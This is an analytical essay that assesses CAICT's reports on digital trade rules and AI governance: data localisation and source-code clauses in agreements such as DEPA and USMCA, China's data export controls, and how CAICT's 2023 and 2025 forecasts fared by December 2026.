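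DEPA is the hardest to summarise because its article on the location of computing facilities reads more like a reminder of promises made elsewhere than a new ban. In the *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement*, published by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, the parties "affirm their level of commitments" on the subject and then quote the CPTPP rule. An annex also excludes the article from mediation and arbitration. The three founders, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore, all belong to CPTPP and could bring a case there, but a DEPA member outside CPTPP could not. CAICT's "should be banned" partly conveys how soft the commitment is but omits the lack of enforcement.

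The table therefore reports the wording of the bans fairly well, but it is a poor guide to how strictly they bind governments. Its entry on source code has the same problem. CAICT says that the USMCA strictly prohibits forced disclosure, but Article 19.16, which protects source code and the algorithms in it, lets a regulator or court demand them for a specific investigation. For AI, that exception may matter more than the ban, because an investigator may need to see how a system reached a harmful decision.

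### How AI changes the rules

An AI service sold across borders is hard to classify under the categories that trade negotiators use. CAICT explains that it resembles a computer service because it runs software and processes data, but also a telecommunications service because it handles users' information remotely over a network. The classification matters because many governments open their markets sector by sector. If a country has opened computer services but limits foreign telecoms companies, the classification may determine whether a foreign chatbot can operate there. CAICT reports that governments haven't agreed on a classification, and it doesn't propose one. The computer category seems the better fit, since a bank that serves customers online isn't usually considered a telecoms company.

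Data rules also have to allow for AI safety checks. The EU and Japan announced an agreement on data flows on 28 October 2023, three days after the American withdrawal at the WTO. According to the EU-Japan Centre for Industrial Cooperation, it came into force on 1 July 2024. The agreement lists restrictions that neither side may impose, including data localisation and requiring official approval before each transfer. These prohibitions could have conflicted with the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to pass an assessment before they go on sale.

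A footnote quoted in International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The EU-Japan Approach to Data Flow Obligations and Exceptions* (2023) solves this problem by allowing either side to require certification of technology products and services, "including Artificial Intelligence", before they are sold. CAICT concludes that this certification doesn't count as prior approval of a data transfer, even though a European customer can't send data to the foreign system until the system is certified. The footnote wouldn't permit the storage rule in the example above, because it covers product checks, not where data is stored. The country would have to rely on the agreement's separate public policy exception.

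CAICT reports that the EU's digital trade agreements with Singapore and South Korea spell out that exception in more detail, recognising measures for trustworthy AI and the protection of society's basic interests as possible grounds for restricting data flows or demanding source code. A government would then not have to argue that AI safety is a legitimate aim, but whether a particular measure goes too far could still be disputed. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's text of the EU–Japan agreement separately requires restrictions to be no greater than necessary.

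CAICT also wants agreements to require more openness about training data, including its sources and the purposes for which companies use it. Its main example is the lawsuit that the social media company Reddit filed in June 2025 against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for training on Reddit content without permission. The case shows why the origin of training data matters, but it is a weak example because it involves two American companies in a Californian court and has little to do with data crossing borders.

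The clauses specifically about AI are much softer. In the 17 agreements that have them, governments mostly promise to share research, discuss regulation and encourage ethical principles. The UK's agreements with Australia and New Zealand, for example, call for ethical frameworks, which CAICT sees as a way to stop countries from lowering standards to attract trade. CAICT adds that the AI clauses have no review mechanism and that governments cannot take breaches to dispute settlement.

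DEPA seems to be an exception to this last point. Under its AI article, the parties need only "endeavour" to promote ethical frameworks, but the annex that removes the data articles from arbitration doesn't list that article. In theory, a member could bring a case about the vague AI promise but not about the much more precise ban on data localisation, though it would be very hard to prove that a government hadn't tried to keep the promise.

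Treaties take years to negotiate and ratify, so governments also use quicker instruments. CAICT cites the April 2024 memorandum in which Britain and the United States agreed to develop common safety tests for AI and to run at least one joint test on a publicly available model. The memorandum is more specific than most of the treaty clauses, but it binds neither side. Others want the trade agreements themselves to cover AI. PECC (2025), a report on updating CPTPP's e-commerce rules, recommends a wider digital economy chapter that would include AI governance, and the technology industry association CCIA (2025) has proposed an AI annex to the USMCA.

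### China's three routes and its export rules

CAICT describes three ways China takes part in making these rules. The first is to improve its own agreements, 11 of which have chapters on digital trade, e-commerce or the digital economy. The early chapters covered matters such as electronic signatures, and newer ones add cybersecurity cooperation and data innovation. The upgrade of the China–Singapore agreement, in force since December 2024, covers access to public telecoms networks. In May 2025, China and ASEAN finished negotiating a new version of their agreement, which has nine new chapters, including one on the digital economy.

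The second route is to seek to join DEPA and CPTPP while testing some of their rules in China's free trade zones. The third is to issue global initiatives. China proposed one on data security in 2020, then the Global AI Governance Initiative, and then one on cross-border data flows at the APEC leaders' meeting in November 2024. The 2024 initiative calls for open, inclusive, secure and non-discriminatory cooperation so that data can move efficiently across borders.

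China's domestic rules are more restrictive than this language suggests. ITPro's *Why does China want to join the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA)?* points to the Personal Information Protection Law, which may require companies to undergo a security assessment before sending personal data abroad and to store the data in China. The storage requirement applies only to operators of critical infrastructure and companies that handle large amounts of personal information. Two further sets of rules, on security assessments and on standard contracts for exporting personal information, had taken effect by the end of 2023.

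China has also loosened these controls. In 2023 CAICT reported that China had narrowed the range of data subject to assessment and given free trade zones more authority. The 2025 report adds that China is extending the zones' "negative lists", which name the data that need official clearance. Data not on the lists can leave the country more easily. These changes are in line with the 2024 initiative, but the government still decides what goes on the lists.

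CAICT doesn't discuss how these controls fit with the agreements that China wants to join. In describing the worldwide rise in localisation, it names India, Turkey and Kenya as countries with many such measures but leaves out China. ITPro sees a conflict with DEPA, but DEPA's public policy exception and lack of arbitration make the legal obstacle smaller than it looks. CPTPP would be a bigger obstacle, because other members could ask a panel to decide whether each Chinese restriction goes further than necessary. China's own agreements and global initiatives carry no comparable risk, so joining CPTPP is the most likely of these to force changes in Chinese law.

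### Leaders and followers

CAICT's country ranking presents China's position more favourably. It puts the United States, Britain, Japan and China among the leaders of rule-making. It calls Canada and Australia "proactive", India "passive", and ASEAN countries such as Malaysia and Vietnam "followers". The ranking includes India and the United States in a sample of CPTPP and RCEP members, though neither country belongs to either agreement. Leblond notes in *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO's Digital Trade Negotiations* that the United States left CPTPP's predecessor in January 2017. CAICT also lists India among the countries that have applied to join CPTPP, probably confusing it with Indonesia, which applied in 2024.

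The selection error matters less than what the ranking measures. Britain, Japan and the United States all have large digital services exports, many agreements and very active domestic regulators. China has fewer agreements, and CAICT groups it with these three partly because of its potential. India is also among the world's ten largest traders in digital services, but CAICT marks it down for having signed only three digital agreements and gives it no credit for potential.

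CAICT also finds that countries with active domestic policies tend to lead internationally. If domestic activity counts towards the leadership score, which is unclear, the method partly guarantees this result. Either way, the number of domestic policies is a poor sign of influence abroad. The United States has more than twice as many policies as Britain and Japan combined, yet it gave up its main data demands at the WTO. Malaysia and Vietnam rank as followers, although as CPTPP members they have accepted stricter data rules than China has under RCEP.

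A better test would be which countries' clauses other governments copy. CAICT has some evidence, since it reports that the African digital protocol borrows from CPTPP and DEPA. On this test, Singapore, Chile and New Zealand would rank far higher than their shares of world trade suggest. CAICT also credits Singapore with more digital trade agreements than any other country, but leaves it out of its discussion of the four types.

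## How the forecasts turned out

CAICT's 2023 white paper closes with forecasts mainly for 2024 and 2025. The outlook in CAICT's 2025 trade rules report mostly describes trends and rarely gives dates. Some forecasts name events already on the diplomatic calendar, others repeat targets that the UN or trade negotiators had set for themselves, and the rest are CAICT's own judgement.

| Forecast | Basis | Verdict by December 2026 |
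|---|---|---|
| **2023 white paper** | | |
| The Summit of the Future produces a Global Digital Compact | Calendar | Borne out |
| The UN sets up a new body for AI | Work already under way | Partly borne out |
| A 2025 UN review tests the multistakeholder model | Calendar | Borne out |
| States conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 | UN target | Not borne out |
| The EU and the US hold two more technology council meetings | Expected schedule | Partly borne out |
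| China and ASEAN finish upgrading their trade agreement in 2024 | Negotiators' target | Not borne out (finished in May 2025) |
| Agreement between China and the US advances AI governance | Judgement | Not borne out |
| Enlarged G20, BRICS and SCO steer digital governance | Judgement | Too vague to judge |
| **2025 trade rules report** | | |
| Rule-making shifts from US leadership to several centres | Judgement | Borne out so far |
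| Small groups of countries make more agreements | Judgement | Borne out so far |
| AI rules become more compatible | Judgement | Not so far |
| ASEAN finishes its digital economy agreement in 2025 | Negotiators' target | Partly borne out |

### The Global Digital Compact and the UN's AI bodies

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding UN agreement on subjects such as internet access, data and AI. CAICT expected it to come out of the Summit of the Future in September 2024. CAICT also asked whether the UN could respond to new problems in time, bring states to agreement and get its own agencies to work together.

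States adopted the Compact at the summit without a vote, so they could still agree on at least a nonbinding text. It was easy to predict that the summit would produce a document, because consultations were well under way when CAICT wrote.

The UN has done less well on coordination. CAICT had counted more than 40 digital mechanisms, and the Compact added a scientific panel on AI, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a working group on data governance that is due to report by 2027. A permanent forum on how states use digital technology, which replaces an older working group, held its first plenary in July 2026, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026). *Developments in the internet governance environment October to December 2025*, by DENIC, the registry for Germany's .de domain, calls coordination among all these processes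 a future challenge.

The forecast of a new AI body was also safe, since CAICT wrote that the UN was already setting one up. States divided the work between two bodies, neither of which can make binding rules. The panel is meant to give all countries the same scientific evidence, and the Dialogue gives each of them a say.

The first Dialogue took place in July 2026. That November, Guterres told the Security Council that countries must use the two bodies "to build effective cooperation", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted them to agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI systems, common methods for checking risks, and safeguards. His requests suggest that the first Dialogue had settled none of the three.

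### The review of the World Summit on the Information Society

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) is a UN process on internet access and governance that began with summits in 2003 and 2005. CAICT expected the twenty-year review of WSIS, due in 2025, to test how well the multistakeholder model works.

The General Assembly adopted the outcome by consensus on 17 December 2025. DENIC considers the most important result to be permanent status for the Internet Governance Forum, which began in 2005 as an experiment. The forum's funding was still unsettled. Germany pledged one million dollars, and the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to propose a lasting solution by September 2026.

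The multistakeholder model also survived a challenge from Russia and some developing countries, which wanted a separate track in the forum where governments would negotiate recommendations. Supporters of the forum refused because this would have changed its character. Under the compromise, the forum will arrange dialogue between governments in which all stakeholders take part.

DENIC counts 51 references to the multistakeholder approach in the outcome, compared with 22 in the 2005 text and 19 in the 2015 review. This is weak evidence of influence, and DENIC favours the model. But it also reports that governments objected to 55 of the 127 paragraphs and kept companies and civil society out of the final talks. An advisory board set up to link the two sides couldn't send even a silent observer. Consensus held only because governments with serious objections agreed to explain them in the hall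 instead of asking for a vote.

American technology companies had more effect from outside the negotiations. When the United States indicated it would probably request a vote, several of them wrote to the State Department in support of the forum. The United States then dropped the idea, although it distanced itself from many paragraphs of the text. The multistakeholder model therefore kept its main forum, but only governments negotiated the final text.

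### The treaty on autonomous weapons

In 2023 CAICT reported that Guterres wanted states to complete a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons in 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says the 2026 deadline was only for starting negotiations. States neither completed a treaty nor started negotiating one by then.

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was the last realistic chance to meet the deadline. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

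That majority couldn't stop the text from being weakened over the week, as Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The conference began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain, and during the night it was reduced to "an instrument". Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both had been removed by 3:30 on Saturday morning.

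States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without settling whether it would be binding. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for legal rules on these weapons, and he blames the United States as well as Russia. ABC News also reports that activists blamed both countries, but the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement".

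CAICT had noted how slow these talks were, which gave it good reason to doubt the 2026 date. It still repeated the UN's target without saying how likely states were to meet it.

### Trade deadlines and pending agreements

The trade forecasts were more accurate. In 2023 CAICT hoped that China and ASEAN would finish upgrading their trade agreement in 2024. They concluded the talks in May 2025 and signed the upgrade that October.

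ASEAN was also negotiating a digital economy agreement among its members, and CAICT expected the talks to finish in 2025. CAICT cited a projection that the agreement would raise the region's digital services exports by 45% and create almost six million jobs. In October 2025 ASEAN announced that it had "substantially concluded" the talks, which usually means that the parties have settled the main points but still have to complete and sign the text. CAICT was therefore right about when the substance would be agreed, but it expected the finished treaty too early.

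The EU–US Trade and Technology Council was a forum in which senior officials coordinated policy. CAICT thought the council's sixth and seventh meetings might lead the two sides to share more information on foreign investment limits and sensitive technologies. The sixth took place in April 2024, but there was no seventh that year. The only result CAICT mentions in its 2025 report is a joint statement on making electronic invoicing systems compatible.

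Progress at the WTO has been slow. A group of members published the text of an Agreement on Electronic Commerce in July 2024, which CAICT called important progress. In September 2025 CAICT reported that the participants were completing their domestic legal procedures. They still disagreed about data flows, local storage, privacy and intellectual property, and CAICT doubted that they could agree on strict common rules. The agreement can become part of the WTO's rules only if every member consents, and India has objected.

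China's applications to DEPA and CPTPP were both still open in September 2025. The DEPA application was further along. CAICT reports several rounds of meetings between chief negotiators, as well as technical talks on data, digital products and consumer trust. South Korea applied two months before China in 2021 and joined DEPA in May 2024. Canada, Costa Rica and Peru were, like China, still in the accession process, and the United Arab Emirates, El Salvador and Ukraine had also applied.

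CAICT reports no negotiations between China and the CPTPP members. Britain applied in the same year as China and joined in December 2024. CAICT does not say when it expects China to join either agreement.

### Several centres of rule-making

In 2025 CAICT predicted that leadership in digital trade rules would continue to spread from the United States to several powers. It expected more rule-making in the Asia-Pacific and a larger role for China. It also thought small groups of countries would make more agreements with each other, partly to protect themselves from American tariffs and geopolitical pressure.

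This forecast was a modest risk, because the United States had already given up its main data demands at the WTO in 2023. Events since September 2025 fit it, although the clearest examples come from AI rather than trade. China founded WAICO with 28 other countries in July 2026. Four months later, France launched a separate agreement, published in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

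Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and ways to shut systems down, and they also promised to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth.

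Neither the United States nor China signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). In the copy published by the Government of the Netherlands, the signatories say that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The absence of the two leading AI powers makes those risks harder to manage.

The United States still has a lot of influence in this more divided system. It helped weaken the text on autonomous weapons and nearly forced a vote on the WSIS outcome. At home, President Trump persuaded several technology executives in September 2026 to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). CAICT had expected Washington to keep using bilateral deals to lower foreign barriers to large US digital platforms. More governments can start agreements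 in a system with several centres, but large states can still block them.

CAICT's forecast of more compatible AI rules has been less accurate. CAICT argued that differences between national rules would push governments to coordinate, and that the UN and the WTO would help. It suggested that a WTO committee on technical barriers to trade could settle disputes over testing and certifying AI products.

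Governments had still not agreed on the basics in November 2026, when Guterres spoke at an AI safety summit in Barbados. He asked them to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also called for credible ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. He leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the plan. The missed deadline on autonomous weapons is a bad precedent, particularly if the new framework also requires consensus.

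### Forecasts that took a risk

The calendar forecasts are a poor test of CAICT's judgement, because anyone with the diplomatic calendar could have written them. In 2023 it listed the coming G20 presidencies of Brazil and South Africa, several Belt and Road events and China's meetings with African and Latin American governments. The list is useful to a reader planning the year. CAICT often adds an open question, which can't turn out to be wrong, such as whether the UN can bring states to agreement.

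CAICT made a riskier prediction that the understanding between Xi and Biden would strongly advance global AI governance. Chinese and US officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. But by the end of 2025, DENIC wrote that the US-China conflict over AI leadership was increasingly overshadowing the global debate.

The forecast about the enlarged G20, BRICS and SCO is harder to assess because CAICT never said what "leading" digital governance would involve. DENIC reports that AI discussions in the G20 had lost momentum, while CAICT points to a BRICS declaration on cooperation in AI and 5G and an SCO plan for digital transformation, both from 2025.

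CAICT was better at choosing subjects than at predicting results. It expected AI talks in 2024 to focus on military uses and false information, partly because more than 70 countries and regions were holding elections that year. Guterres named both among the main AI risks to peace in his 2026 speech to the Security Council. CAICT also said that AI disinformation would seriously damage politics, but it gave no way to measure the damage.

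CAICT's predictions of division have so far been more accurate than its predictions of cooperation. More groups and centres have appeared, while the weapons treaty, the agreement between China and the United States and compatible AI rules have not. There are too few forecasts to prove a bias, but the pattern is what one would expect if CAICT too readily treated official hopes for cooperation as evidence that it would happen.

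The 2025 forecasts are also hard to disprove. CAICT expects trade rules to become more fragmented and AI rules to become more compatible. Both could happen, since the first forecast is about groups of countries and the second is about technical standards. But neither forecast includes dates or measures, so CAICT could cite almost any new agreement as support for one or the other.

One of the white paper's forecasts is numerical. CAICT expected the number of new or changed data governance measures to grow by more than 35% in 2023, from 1,028 the year before to at least 1,388. The database already had 952 for the first half of the year, so the second half needed only 436, less than half as many. The forecast was cautious, but readers could check it. The 2025 report doesn't return to it.

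The 2023 outlook treated the elections of 2024 as targets for disinformation, but its biggest omission was the possibility that the American one would change US policy. DENIC writes that the United States had been a constructive partner in multistakeholder digital policy for more than 20 years. In April 2025, three months after Trump returned to office, the United States voted against the UN resolution that prepared the WSIS review.
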